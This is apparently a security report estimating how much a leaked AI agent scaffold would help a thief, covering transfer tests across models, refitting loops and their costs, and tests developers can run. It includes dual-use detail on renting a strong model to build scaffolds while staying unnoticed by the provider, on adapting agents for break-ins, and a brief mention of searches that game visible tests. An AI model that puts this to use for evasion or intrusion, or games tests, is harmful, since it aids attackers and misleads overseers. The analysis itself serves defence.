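Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of base scaffold. Lewis's control version couldn't continue once its context window was full, though any popular coding product can. The rise from 43 to 72 therefore shows the value of having some method of shortening the record, but is little evidence of whether a secret method would beat the free ones. Similarly, the CORE-Bench team suspected that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, were hindering stronger ones. A good base scaffold can be simple. Mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line, was enough for the coding tasks Liu and Han used.

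How much a scaffold adds depends on the task, because each part helps only on work that needs it. Wang and colleagues built a small scaffold whose parts they could switch off one at a time, and limited each request to about 65,000 tokens. Switching off the summarising of old history cut Qwen3.6's success rate on long web browser jobs from 44% to about 5%, but made no difference on short clinical calculations. The commercial-style scaffolds, which normally have larger context windows, summarised in only 2% to 5% of runs. A thief who runs a downloaded model on modest hardware may have to use a small context window, and would then benefit more from good memory management than these products' usual users do.

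Some scaffolds score better because they return an answer more often. On the calculation and patient-history tasks, Wang and colleagues found that the share of runs ending in an answer differed between scaffolds by up to 54 points for the same model. On questions that every scaffold had answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored finishing and solving separately for four scaffolds and found that the one that finished most reliably was not always the one that solved the most tasks. A thief would still benefit from a scaffold that finishes more often, but the improvement may come from a trivial repair that an engineer could make without the leaked code.

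Liu and Han traced one of their exceptions to how the scaffolds handle overlong responses. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the larger task set. The model often exceeded the response length limit. When it did, Claude Code prompted it to continue, while OpenCode let the run end, which happened 34 times. Raising the limit recovered some of the lost tasks, but too few to be statistically conclusive. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks, but the two were within 2 points of each other on the larger set.

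The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models gain less from scaffolds, which would make the danger from scaffolds fade as models improve. Starace predicted this before collecting any data, but on the harder questions, the strongest Anthropic model gained the most. *Harness-Bench* (2026) covers ten models, seven scaffolds and 274 tasks. On one measure of success, better models varied much less between scaffolds (a rank correlation of −0.73), but on another the relationship disappeared (+0.16).

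### Getting the same gain from more tokens

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) proposed a common unit for such gains, called the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, researchers measure a model's score with and without the improvement. If the model was trained with an amount of compute C, they then estimate C′, the training compute an unimproved model would need to reach the higher score. The gain is C′/C. If a scaffold lifts a model to a score that would otherwise take five times the training compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 5.

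Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of more than 10 for an agent scaffold called LATS on a set of short programming problems. The comparison was with a model that answered after receiving only a few worked examples, which is about the weakest baseline possible, and LATS cost about 80 times as much to run. The figure is therefore less alarming than it would otherwise be for software that anyone could copy. Davidson and colleagues based it on other people's published results and had little confidence in any single figure of this kind. The estimate is now useful mainly as a reminder to ask how much of a scaffold's gain comes from its design and how much from the extra tokens.

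The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the effect of using more tokens without a new scaffold design. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

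A few months later, AISI's *More compute, more capability* expressed this as a time horizon, defined here as the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. On one simulated network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

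None of the comparisons of finished coding scaffolds shows anything close to a sevenfold increase in time horizon. In cyber work, an attacker who uses a free scaffold and spends a few more dollars per attempt may therefore achieve more than an attacker with a better scaffold and a small budget. If a leaked scaffold raises success rates only as much as a larger budget would, it is worth roughly the money it saves the thief.

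However, the effects of tokens and scaffolds can't be fully separated. An agent can use 50 million tokens only if something keeps its record within the context window, and AISI added a tool to do this. AISI says it cannot measure precisely how much the scaffold and the model each contributed, although newer models made better use of large budgets than older ones in the same type of scaffold.

More tokens don't help on every task, either. AISI found that every model levelled off on a set of health questions, and METR found that quadrupling Claude Code's budget made almost no difference. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise finds that the value of a larger budget varies across its seven benchmarks. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written. When it can't, a scaffold that contains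 an expert's way of checking results could be harder to replace by buying more tokens.

### More reliable, or able to do more?

A scaffold can raise a model's score by making it succeed more often at tasks it could already do some of the time, which researchers call elicitation, or by letting it do tasks it could not do before, which they call expansion. The usual score, from one try per task, doesn't show how much of the gain came from each.

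*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) separated them by giving the agent many tries at each task. Its measure, pass@k, is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k tries. If the agent succeeds in c of n recorded tries at a task, the chance that k tries drawn at random from those n include at least one success is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Averaging this chance over all tasks gives the estimate of pass@k.

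Suppose a base scaffold solves a task 10% of the time and a better one solves it 60% of the time. With one try, the better scaffold leads by 50 percentage points. With 64 tries, the base scaffold has a 99.9% chance of at least one success, so the lead almost disappears. If the base scaffold never solves the task, more tries won't close the gap.

Kim and colleagues had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite simple scaffolds and kept the versions that scored best on separate validation tasks. In one benchmark, LawBench, the model has to identify the criminal charges in a legal case. On 100 test cases, the new scaffold raised a small open-weight model's one-try score by 25 points. With 64 tries, the model solved 56 cases at least once with the new scaffold and 53 with the old one, gaining seven cases and losing four. The small model in the new scaffold also beat a model six times larger in the old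 scaffold by 16 points with one try, but trailed it by 4 points with 64.

The same limit appeared on the hardest part of HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions need facts from more than one article. Within 128 tries, the original scaffold solved 71% of these questions and the rewritten ones solved between 71% and 73%, while a larger model in the original scaffold solved 78%. Kim and colleagues then repeated the rewriting with a larger share of hard questions. The one-try score rose almost to the larger model's, but the number of hard questions solved within 128 tries did not change.

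Other cases clearly showed expansion. One question asked about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold's second search just restated the question, so in 128 tries the model never saw the article it needed. With the same model, a rewritten scaffold searched for what the first search had found, reached the article in 125 tries and got the answer right in 122. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone-style apps, rewriting the scaffold raised the share of hard tasks solved within 128 tries from 83% to between 89% and 92%. Expansion seems more likely when the agent can retrieve new information than when it has to answer from a fixed text.

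How much the difference matters to a thief depends on whether they can try repeatedly and recognise success. If they can do both, they have little need of a scaffold that only makes success more frequent. They do need one if they get only one chance before the target notices, or if they can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. For example, 64 guesses at the charges in a legal case are no use without the answer key.

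A developer assessing an internal scaffold for dangerous work should therefore give the base scaffold many tries at the hardest tasks, and look for ones it never solves but the internal scaffold solves regularly. Those tasks are the best evidence that a thief would gain an ability and not just save time. Repeated failure doesn't prove that the base scaffold can't solve a task, since an agent that fails 64 times in a row could still have a success rate of nearly 5%.

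## Testing the scaffold unchanged on other models

A developer usually builds and tests a scaffold with its own best model. A thief who copies the scaffold will often have to run it on a different model, such as an open-weight model or one rented from another company. The developer can check how well that would work with a transfer test, which runs the scaffold unchanged on those models. The source model is the one the developer built the scaffold for, and a receiving model is any other model that runs it.

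A fair test compares each receiving model with itself. If h is the leaked scaffold and b is the base scaffold, the transfer gain on receiving model r is

T(r) = score(r, h) − score(r, b)

In the notation used earlier to split a score into its parts, this equals

T(r) = [β(h) − β(b)] + [γ(r, h) − γ(r, b)]

The first bracket is the scaffold's average advantage across the models in the test. The second is the model-scaffold interaction, which can be positive for the source model and negative for the thief's model. A large gain on the source model therefore doesn't guarantee a gain on another model.

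The transfer tests below come from research on automatic scaffold search, in which an AI agent repeatedly edits another agent's scaffold and keeps the changes that seem to work. These researchers have a reason to hope for good transfer, because it would suggest that their method found something general.

### Gains on new tasks

The best-measured result is modest. In *AutoSaddler*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to improve a scaffold for GAIA2, a benchmark in which the agent acts as an assistant on a simulated smartphone. Their program ran batches of tasks, diagnosed the failures, patched the scaffold and checked promising patches on separate tasks. In the final test, on 300 tasks from three simulated users who had not appeared during this process, the success rate with Opus 4.6 rose from 53.0% to 62.0%.

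Park and colleagues then replaced Opus 4.6 with Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, and kept the scaffold unchanged. Haiku's score rose from 30.0% to 35.6%, a gain 62% as large as Opus's. They ran each version three times, with standard deviations of 1.8 and 0.8 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But Anthropic makes both models, so the test is better evidence about a thief with a weaker model than about one with another company's model.

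Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOHARNESS*, tried more receiving models on far fewer tasks. Their program built a scaffold around OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, using most of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, where an agent works at a command line. They kept 18 tasks for testing. The scaffold raised GPT-5.3-Codex from 72.2% to 80.6% on those tasks, and all six receiving models improved too:

| Receiving model | Open-weight? | Base scaffold | Borrowed scaffold | Change in points |
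|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Yes | 50.0% | 73.3% | +23.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | 33.3% | 44.4% | +11.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Yes | 44.4% | 52.8% | +8.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 61.1% | 69.4% | +8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 53.0% | 58.3% | +5.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 50.0% | 53.8% | +3.8 |

The average gain is 10.0 points. Huang and colleagues give 9.8, which matches the figures only if the average includes the source model. The three open-weight models gained 14.3 points on average and the three closed ones 5.8, though GLM-5 accounts for much of the difference.

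Each of the 18 tasks is worth 5.6 points. Liu and Han found that 13% of task outcomes flipped between unchanged reruns. At that rate, the gap between two single runs of 18 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 8 points from chance alone. Huang and colleagues averaged repeated runs, which reduces the noise, but they report no confidence intervals. The individual gains, except GLM-5's, are therefore weak evidence.

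The pattern across models is more convincing, because if the scaffold made no difference, all six models would improve only about once in 64 tries. But all six were tested on the same 18 tasks, so if those tasks happened to suit the scaffold, all six gains would be too high.

GPT-5.3-Codex's base score of 72.2% matches its score in the Codex scaffold elsewhere in the paper, so the base scaffold was probably Codex. If so, the borrowed scaffold outperformed one that anyone can download, and that gain is closer to marginal uplift than a gain over a bare agent loop would be.

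Besides its code, MemoHarness includes a bank of records from past runs, with notes on what failed and why, which it uses to adjust the scaffold for each new task. Huang and colleagues did not fully separate the bank's effect from that of the rest of the system. A thief who copied the code without the bank might gain much less, so a developer with a similar system should include the stored records in its inventory of what could leak.

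In a third study, *HarnessNet*, Qiu, Seneviratne and colleagues (2026) tested much smaller models. They linked four agents, all running the open-weight Qwen3.5-9B, and had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the agents' scaffolds after failures. On 109 tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, Qwen3.5-9B solved 12% alone and about 70% in the finished system. Qiu and colleagues then replaced it with two other small open-weight models, both of which had failed most of the tasks without a scaffold. Google's Gemma 4 solved 69% and Ornith 1.5 solved 50%.

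Gains this large are not luck, but the comparison favors the scaffolds because the baseline was the model with no evolved scaffold. A far stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the scaffolds, so it could put its own understanding of the tasks into rules that a small model then followed. Someone who stole such a scaffold would get some of the stronger model's help without access to that model.

### Gains on tasks the scaffold had already seen

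Two other studies also report gains on every model given the scaffolds, but they tested the scaffolds on the same tasks used to develop them. Some of the gain may come from facts about those tasks, which would help any model but be useless to a thief with different tasks.

In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with a scaffold whose only tool was a command line. Over ten rounds, an agent read the records of past runs and edited the scaffold, predicting which tasks each edit would fix. The program reversed edits that failed the next round's check. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, the score of GPT-5.4 at its "high" reasoning setting rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% in Codex.

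With the finished scaffold, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 51.7% to 61.8%, Qwen3.6-Plus from 56.2% to 62.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 36.5% to 41.6%. Lin and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 at its "medium" and "xhigh" settings, which make the model reason less or more before it acts, and its score rose 2.3 points at each. These two tests covered only other settings of the source model, so they provide little evidence of how much the scaffold would help a thief who runs a different model.

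A gain of 2.3 points on 89 tasks is about two tasks, and unchanged reruns can differ by that much. In *VERSE*, another study of scaffold search, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) evaluated the same starting scaffold twice on 108 coding tasks, averaging three runs each time, and got 33.95% and 31.79%. DeepSeek's gain of 10.1 points is much harder to attribute to noise.

Lin and colleagues also ran their scaffold on different tasks, keeping GPT-5.4 as the model. On 500 software issues from SWE-bench Verified, it used 12% fewer tokens than the single-tool starting scaffold but solved only about two more issues (75.6% against 75.2%). Its gain on Terminal-Bench 2 with the same model had been 7.3 points. A thief whose tasks differ from the developer's could likewise lose most of the gain.

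In *HARNESS²*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to refine a scaffold for Gemini 3.5 Flash, then ran it on three other models. They tested it on 40 coding tasks and 25 office tasks from WorkBuddy-Bench. On the coding tasks, GLM-5 gained 17.3 points, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 2.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash gained 0.3. On the office tasks, Opus 4.8 gained 1.1 points and Gemini 3.7 Flash gained 6.4. With so few tasks, only GLM-5's gain clearly stands out from noise.

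The concern about task facts is greatest here. Xu and colleagues refined the scaffold on the test tasks themselves, and they instructed the editing model to add verified facts about each task's files to the scaffold, such as which columns in two spreadsheets match. The editing model never saw the answers or the scores, but a model that receives these notes still has less work to do than one that starts without them.

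In the same study, Xu and colleagues also refined scaffolds for GLM-5 directly. One round of refinement raised its coding score by 18.7 points, and a version with a larger budget raised it by 23.5. The scaffold borrowed from Gemini had added 17.3 points, which is 93% of the smaller gain and 74% of the larger. In this case, a thief would have gained most of the benefit without adapting the scaffold. However, the comparison covers only one model and 40 tasks, and all three scaffolds had the advantage of being developed with access to those tasks.

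### Gains that disappeared on another model

Lin and colleagues begin from the premise that a scaffold tuned for one model often does worse on another. Park and colleagues' results contain an example. Besides their full method, they tested two rival search methods and three versions of their own with a part removed. All six scaffolds came from searches with Opus 4.6, and they ran all six on Haiku 4.5 too. The table gives each scaffold's change in points from the default one:

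| How the search worked | Opus 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full AutoSaddler | +9.0 | +5.6 |
| AutoSaddler without detailed diagnosis of failures | +4.8 | −0.8 |
| AutoSaddler without a fixed list of patch types | +3.9 | +2.0 |
| GEPA, which edits only the prompt | +1.6 | +1.4 |
| Meta-Harness, which edits the whole scaffold freely | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| AutoSaddler without reflection or checks on separate tasks | −2.4 | −3.1 |

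The second row shows that a search based on guesses about the causes of failure, made from a quick reading, still helped Opus by almost 5 points, but the gain disappeared on Haiku. Whether that is worrying or welcome depends on who holds the scaffold. This version's scores varied by 3 to 4 points between runs, so the true effect on Haiku could be somewhat above or below zero.

In the rest of the table, scaffolds that did little for Opus also did little for Haiku, and the one that harmed Opus also harmed Haiku. At least in this set, a scaffold's gain on its own model is a fair first guess at whether it will help another model, though the other model usually gains less.

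One of the hand-built scaffolds described earlier also failed to transfer. On CORE-Bench, Claude Code greatly helped Claude Opus 4.5 but made the older Opus 4.1 perform worse. Claude Code also had no advantage over mini-SWE-agent in Liu and Han's tests, but that is hardly a failure to transfer, because it added little to Anthropic's own model either.

### Why some gains carry over

One explanation fits much of this. A scaffold's gain is the sum of many small repairs, and each repair helps only a model that makes the corresponding error. Repairs for errors that most models make should carry over, while corrections of one model's habits should not. A simple version of the idea is

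gain on model m = Σₖ pₘ(k) × f(k) − cₘ

Here pₘ(k) is the share of tasks that model m fails because of error k, f(k) is the fraction of those failures that the scaffold repairs, and cₘ is the share of tasks that the model used to solve and now fails because of the scaffold.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the source model fails 10% of tasks because it stops too early and 8% because it formats its tool requests badly. The scaffold fixes half of each kind of failure but causes new failures on 1% of tasks, for a gain of 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 points. A receiving model stops too early on 20% of tasks but never formats a request badly. The formatting rules don't help this model and cause extra failures, so the scaffold breaks 4% of its tasks and it gains 10 + 0 − 4 = 6 points. If the scaffold also broke 4% of tasks for a model that made neither error, that model would lose 4 points.

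Real scaffolds contain both sorts of repair. The scaffold that Lin and colleagues evolved makes the agent check its work once before it can finish, which should help any model that tends to stop early. Its limits on steps and time suited GPT-5.4 at its "high" setting. At "xhigh" the model reasons for longer, and more of its attempts run out of time, which Lin and colleagues count as failures. They offer this as one reason the gain fell from 7.3 points to 2.3, although noise could explain some of the difference.

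Repairs can do damage even on the source model. In one of Park and colleagues' searches, a patch forced the agent to use a new tool whenever it tried to send the user a certain kind of message. The patch applied too broadly, and the share of previously solved tasks that now failed rose from 8% to 22%. A developer testing its scaffold on its own model would notice this damage and remove the patch, but would miss a rule that harms only other companies' models.

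If the explanation is right, the source model should benefit from both kinds of repair and other models mainly from the shared ones. The share of failures that a scaffold removes is a better measure of this than raw gains, which can hide the pattern because a weaker model fails more tasks and has more to gain. Calculated from the published scores, that share was 24% for GPT-5.4, 21% for DeepSeek, 14% for Qwen and 8% for Gemini with Lin and colleagues' scaffold. Park and colleagues' scaffold removed 19% of Opus's failures and 8% of Haiku's. Huang and colleagues' scaffold removed 30% of GPT-5.3-Codex's failures and between 8% and 21% of failures for five of the six receiving models.

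The source model usually does best on this measure, as the explanation predicts, but that doesn't prove the explanation. A weak model may also fail tasks that it couldn't do with any scaffold.

GLM-5 is the exception, as the borrowed scaffold removed 47% of its failures in Huang and colleagues' test and 42% on Xu and colleagues' coding tasks. Meta-Harness, which Xu and colleagues used for comparison, also raised GLM-5's coding score by 11 points in one starting scaffold and 20 in another. GLM-5 may have had some common weakness that almost any decent scaffold repairs, but this is a guess because neither study identifies one.

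Other explanations fit the results less well. Lin and colleagues suggest that models with more room to improve rely more on the scaffold, but the weakest model in their test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gained the least of the three models from other companies. In Huang and colleagues' test, GLM-5 and GPT-4.1 both started at 50% but gained 23.3 and 3.8 points respectively, so the starting score clearly isn't enough to predict the gain.

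Similarity to the source model isn't a reliable guide to how well a scaffold will work on another model either. Ornith 1.5 is a modified version of Qwen3.5-9B, the source model in Qiu and colleagues' study, yet it scored 19 points lower than the unrelated Gemma 4 with the same scaffolds. A developer can't assume its scaffold is safe just because the available open-weight models differ from its own model.

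Lin and colleagues also propose that a scaffold's working parts carry over while written advice about strategy does not. They added each part of their finished scaffold to the starting one separately. The long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 points, the tools by 3.3 and the control code by 2.2, while the new system prompt lowered it by 2.3. Park and colleagues found a similar difference between patches to code and patches to text. Both repaired about the same share of failures (55% for code and 58% for text), but the text patches broke 17% of the tasks that had been working, compared with 8% for the code patches.

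This evidence is weaker than it looks because both groups tested the separate parts only on the source models. The text in a scaffold can also be valuable. Lin and colleagues got their largest single gain from a memory consisting of 12 written lessons. When Xu and colleagues removed parts of a finished scaffold, performance fell by 5.3 points without its skills, which are mostly written procedures, and by 3.7 points without its scripts. Developers should therefore protect a scaffold's written material as well as its code.

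### Making up for a weaker model

The gain on a particular model can give the wrong impression of what a thief achieves, because the thief gets to choose the model. It is better to compare the best score the thief could reach with the leaked scaffold and the best score they could reach without it:

best over r of score(r, h) − best over r of score(r, b)

A thief who could use any of the three models from other companies in Lin and colleagues' test would gain 6.3 points from the scaffold, less than the largest gain for a single model, DeepSeek's 10.1 points. This is because Qwen3.6-Plus was the best of the three both without the scaffold, at 56.2%, and with it, at 62.5%.

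Huang and colleagues' test suggests that a stolen scaffold would greatly help a thief limited to open-weight models. GLM-5 was the best of the three open-weight models both with and without the borrowed scaffold, so the thief's best option improved by the full 23.3 points. With the borrowed scaffold, GLM-5 scored 73.3%, about the same as GPT-5.3-Codex in the base scaffold (72.2%). Stealing the scaffold would therefore help this thief about as much as getting access to a leading closed model, though the comparison is rough because the scores come from 18 tasks.

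In Xu and colleagues' coding results, GLM-5 with the borrowed scaffold also outscored Gemini 3.5 Flash without it, 75.8% to 73.4%. The scaffold didn't close the gap in the other two cases that are easy to check. Haiku 4.5 scored 35.6% with AutoSaddler's scaffold, while Opus 4.6 scored 53.0% without it. Qwen3.6-Plus stayed 7 points below GPT-5.4's starting score.

Whether a scaffold can replace a better model depends heavily on which open-weight models exist at the time. A developer should repeat the test when a strong new one comes out, because a scaffold that was of little use to a thief may become more useful within months.

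### What a developer should measure before a leak

Published results can show that scaffolds transfer between models, but they are a poor basis for rating a particular scaffold. These five transfer studies all used scaffolds built by automatic search, which worked through one model's failures. A scaffold that experts wrote by hand might be less tied to its source model, because it describes how to do the job, or more tied to it, if they spent months tuning the prompts to that model. None of the studies tested a scaffold built specifically for dangerous work, such as breaking into computer systems. The models that received the scaffolds are also older than Kimi K3 or Mistral Large 4, which a thief could download today.

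A developer with a sensitive internal scaffold can run its own test. It should cover the following:

- **Models.** Test the strongest open-weight model available, a smaller one that runs on modest hardware, and a commercial model that a thief could rent. The cheapest thief to imagine is not always the most dangerous.
- **Base scaffolds.** Run every model in a minimal scaffold and in the best free one. The first comparison shows what the scaffold does, and the second is the one that bears on marginal uplift.
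- **The version a thief would find.** Include the stored notes and records if they sit beside the code. The newest version isn't always the best one. Across 18 of Wang and colleagues' runs in *VERSE*, the scaffold that did best on a separate set of tasks equalled or beat the last one produced in 15, by up to 6.8 points.
- **New tasks.** Use tasks that nobody consulted while building the scaffold, and preferably some of a different kind. Otherwise the test may measure how well the scaffold remembers its own examples.
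- **Separate parts.** Add the memory, tools, control code and prompts to the free scaffold separately, on the receiving model. If a short list of lessons gives most of the gain, the developer needs to protect that list most carefully.
- **Failures by cause.** Sort each model's failures before the transfer run and predict which ones the scaffold will repair. This would test the explanation above properly, and it would help to predict the effect on models that don't exist yet.

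The number of tasks needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference to be detected, so Liu and Han's 445 tasks for detecting a 5-point difference would fall to about 110 for a 10-point difference. Few developers will have that many realistic tasks for testing a dangerous skill. Repeating each task several times reduces the noise between reruns but doesn't broaden a narrow set of tasks.

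A thief will use whichever model works best with the scaffold, so the highest score matters more than the average. But if the developer tests ten models on a few dozen tasks, the highest score will probably be partly due to luck. The developer can correct for this by running the scaffold with the top-scoring model again on new tasks and reporting the second score.

If the unchanged scaffold adds nothing to any model the thief could get, the developer has learned only that it is of little immediate use in that form. The thief may still be able to adapt it, which could take minutes if the problem is as simple as a time limit that doesn't suit the new model.

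## Estimating what it costs to refit a scaffold to another model

Refitting a scaffold means adapting it to a model other than the one its developer designed it for. A thief can refit a stolen scaffold that transfers poorly, so the developer also has to estimate how much refitting would raise the thief's score and what it would cost. The kind of automatic search that produced the scaffolds in the transfer tests can do much of the refitting.

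### An automatic refitting loop

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, gave three open-weight models a minimal scaffold and had each model improve it for its own use, without help from a stronger one. Each round of their loop has five steps:

1. Run the tasks. The model attempts two groups of practice tasks, and an automatic checker marks every attempt.
2. Read the failures. A program sorts the failures in the first group by cause. Two runs that both ran out of time may need different repairs, so the sorting considers what the agent did as well as how the run ended.
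3. Propose changes. The same model reads the sorted failures and writes several small edits to the scaffold, each aimed at one cause.
4. Test them. The model attempts both groups of tasks again with each edited scaffold.
5. Keep or discard. An edit survives if it raises the number of passes in at least one group and lowers it in neither. The loop merges the surviving edits and starts again.

Many of the surviving edits were only a sentence or two long. MiniMax M2.5's scaffold gained an instruction to create the required output file early and a rule that interrupts the model after 50 tool messages with an instruction to stop repeating itself. GLM-5 had been losing its settings between commands, so an instruction to make them persist was added to its scaffold.

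Scores improved for all nine combinations of model and benchmark. GLM-5 had both the largest gain, from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, and the smallest, from 52.0% to 55.5% on SWE-bench Verified. The second group of tasks isn't a fully independent test, because the loop used it to decide which edits to keep. The models started with a bare scaffold, so some of the gain came from ordinary features that a stolen scaffold would already have.

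A repair loop wastes money on failures that no scaffold can fix. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) gives a simple way to identify them. If the model solves the task on some retries, or finds the right repair but a tool rejects it, the scaffold is probably at fault. If the tools work and every attempt still fails on the substance, the model probably lacks the ability. A developer can sort the failures from its own transfer test this way to estimate roughly how much a thief could gain by refitting.

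### Tasks, money and skill

The loop doesn't need many tasks. Shah and Kathrotia used 12 to find faults and 8 to check the edits. After 100 practice runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 40% of 40 new coding tasks, up from 5%. But their starting scaffold was very poor. It stopped the agent after 12 turns and never shortened the record, so any decent free scaffold would have provided much of that gain.

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the clearest cost estimate in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*. They started with a generic scaffold in which a leading closed model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, already did well, and refitted it to three small open-weight models for seven kinds of office and programming work. Each run of the refitting loop had a budget of $20, which covered the practice runs, the tests and the fees for using Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the edits. They chose $20 because gains in early trials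 had levelled off by that point. They ran the loop three times for each pairing of model and task and kept the best result, so each pairing cost $60 and all 21 cost $1,260.

Sixteen of the 21 pairings improved significantly. Gemma 4, the best small model, rose from an average of 31% to 80%, compared with 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the generic scaffold. The thief's situation is similar, with a scaffold that works with a strong closed model but fails with a weaker open one.

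Refitting worked less well when Yang and colleagues made the practice tasks more varied. The refitted scaffolds' average score fell from 89% to 68% because one set of instructions no longer suited every task. The weakest model, Ministral 3 8B, still scored 0% on two of the seven kinds of work after refitting. A thief who wants a general-purpose hacking agent should therefore expect worse results for $60 than one who wants to automate a single repetitive procedure.

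The price also depends on how much each attempt costs. In a loop like the one in *Self-Harness*, the number of practice runs is

runs = N × r × T × (K + 1)

Here N is the number of tasks, r the attempts at each task, T the number of rounds and K the number of edits tested per round. The extra 1 is the current scaffold, which the loop also tests. With 64 tasks, two attempts each, and (for illustration) four rounds of three edits, the loop makes 2,048 runs. The small models in Yang and colleagues' study cost between 4 and 11 cents per attempt. At 5 cents, 2,048 runs cost about $100. AISI's hacking attempts with a large token budget cost about $10 each on average, and at that price the runs would cost about $20,000. A thief could reduce this by testing each edit on a few tasks first and discarding the failures, as Yang and colleagues did, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could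 afford the full price.

The person running the loop needs to be a competent software engineer, but not an AI researcher. Yang and colleagues have published their code. The main technical risk is that a careless thief could end up with a scaffold that scores well by exploiting the tests but fails at the real job. Shah and Kathrotia describe searches that produced programs which passed every visible test and failed the hidden ones.

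For dangerous work, the automatic checker may be harder to get than the money. A program can confirm that an agent has broken into a practice computer. But if success can be seen only after weeks or in a laboratory, the loop gets too little feedback to choose between edits. A developer with practice tasks and a checker for such work should list them in its leak inventory and store them away from the scaffold, because one theft could otherwise give the thief both the scaffold and the means to refit it.

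### Renting a strong model to build for a weaker one

In Yang and colleagues' trials, a cheaper model allowed more rounds of editing but produced worse scaffolds. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the builder, the model that writes the scaffold, much more thoroughly. They tested eight builder models, one at four levels of reasoning effort, for 11 configurations in all. Every builder wrote scaffolds for the same weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini.

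The tasks were multiple-choice questions about what people in a story or scene know, believe or want. Each builder worked in an ordinary coding product such as Cursor or Claude Code. The builder received 195 practice questions with answers, wrote a scaffold, tested it, read the mistakes and revised it. Builders typically went through the practice questions about five times. A person then ran the finished scaffold on the full set of 3,900 questions.

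All 11 configurations beat GPT-5.4-mini's unscaffolded score. The table gives the average accuracy over four benchmarks for some of them:

| Model answering the questions | Who built the scaffold | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | No scaffold | 0.488 |
| GPT-5.4, a larger model | No scaffold | 0.619 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Grok-0.1, the weakest builder | 0.563 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini itself | 0.681 |
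| GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest effort | 0.856 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5, the best builder | 0.875 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Human researchers | 0.939 |

GPT-5.5's best single scaffold scored 0.912, far above the larger model without a scaffold.

This would encourage a thief who can rent a strong model but wants to run a weaker one privately. The thief needs the strong model only to build or refit the scaffold, which then runs with a downloaded model on the thief's own machines. The strong model's provider could notice the building work, but much of it looks like ordinary programming unless the practice tasks reveal its purpose. Closing the account later wouldn't disable the finished scaffold. A thief worried about detection could skip the rented model and accept a smaller gain, since even GPT-5.4-mini built itself a scaffold that made it perform better than GPT-5.4.

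However, much of the improvement came from bypassing the weak model, GPT-5.4-mini, because many of the scaffolds contained code that worked out answers by fixed rules. In one run, such code answered essentially all the questions and scored 0.879. Scaffolds that answered more questions in code usually scored higher (a correlation of 0.72). This works when the questions follow a pattern that a program can exploit. Breaking into an unfamiliar computer network involves far fewer such patterns, so the gains there would probably be smaller.

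The builder's ability may also matter less for refitting a scaffold than for building one from scratch. Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments in which mid-sized models proposed edits to prompts and written procedures about as useful as those from leading models. Qian and colleagues' builders had the harder job of designing a whole program. A thief who starts with a working scaffold may need only edits that a good open-weight model can write.

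Cheap refitting makes a leak worse in one way and less important in another. It helps the thief adapt the stolen scaffold, but the same loop can improve a scaffold that anyone may download. A developer should therefore spend the same refitting budget on both and compare the results:

score(r, leaked scaffold after refitting) − score(r, free scaffold after refitting)

As before, r is the receiving model. If the two scores meet after $500 of refitting, the leak has saved the thief about $500 and some time. If the leaked scaffold stays ahead however long the loop runs, it contains something that the loop can't easily find.

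### How training ties a model to its scaffold

Developers often finish training a model by having it practise inside a scaffold. The model gets better at the tasks, but it also learns that scaffold's tool names, request format and error messages. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) calls the resulting problem format overfitting. When the format of tool requests changes, the model writes many more requests that the scaffold can't read.

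Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, reproduced this in the ALFWorld household simulation. They trained models in a scaffold with minimal tool descriptions, then renamed the tools and merged 13 of them into 5. The tools could still do the same things, but the models' success rate dropped sharply. Training in a scaffold with richer guidance made the models more robust to the change.

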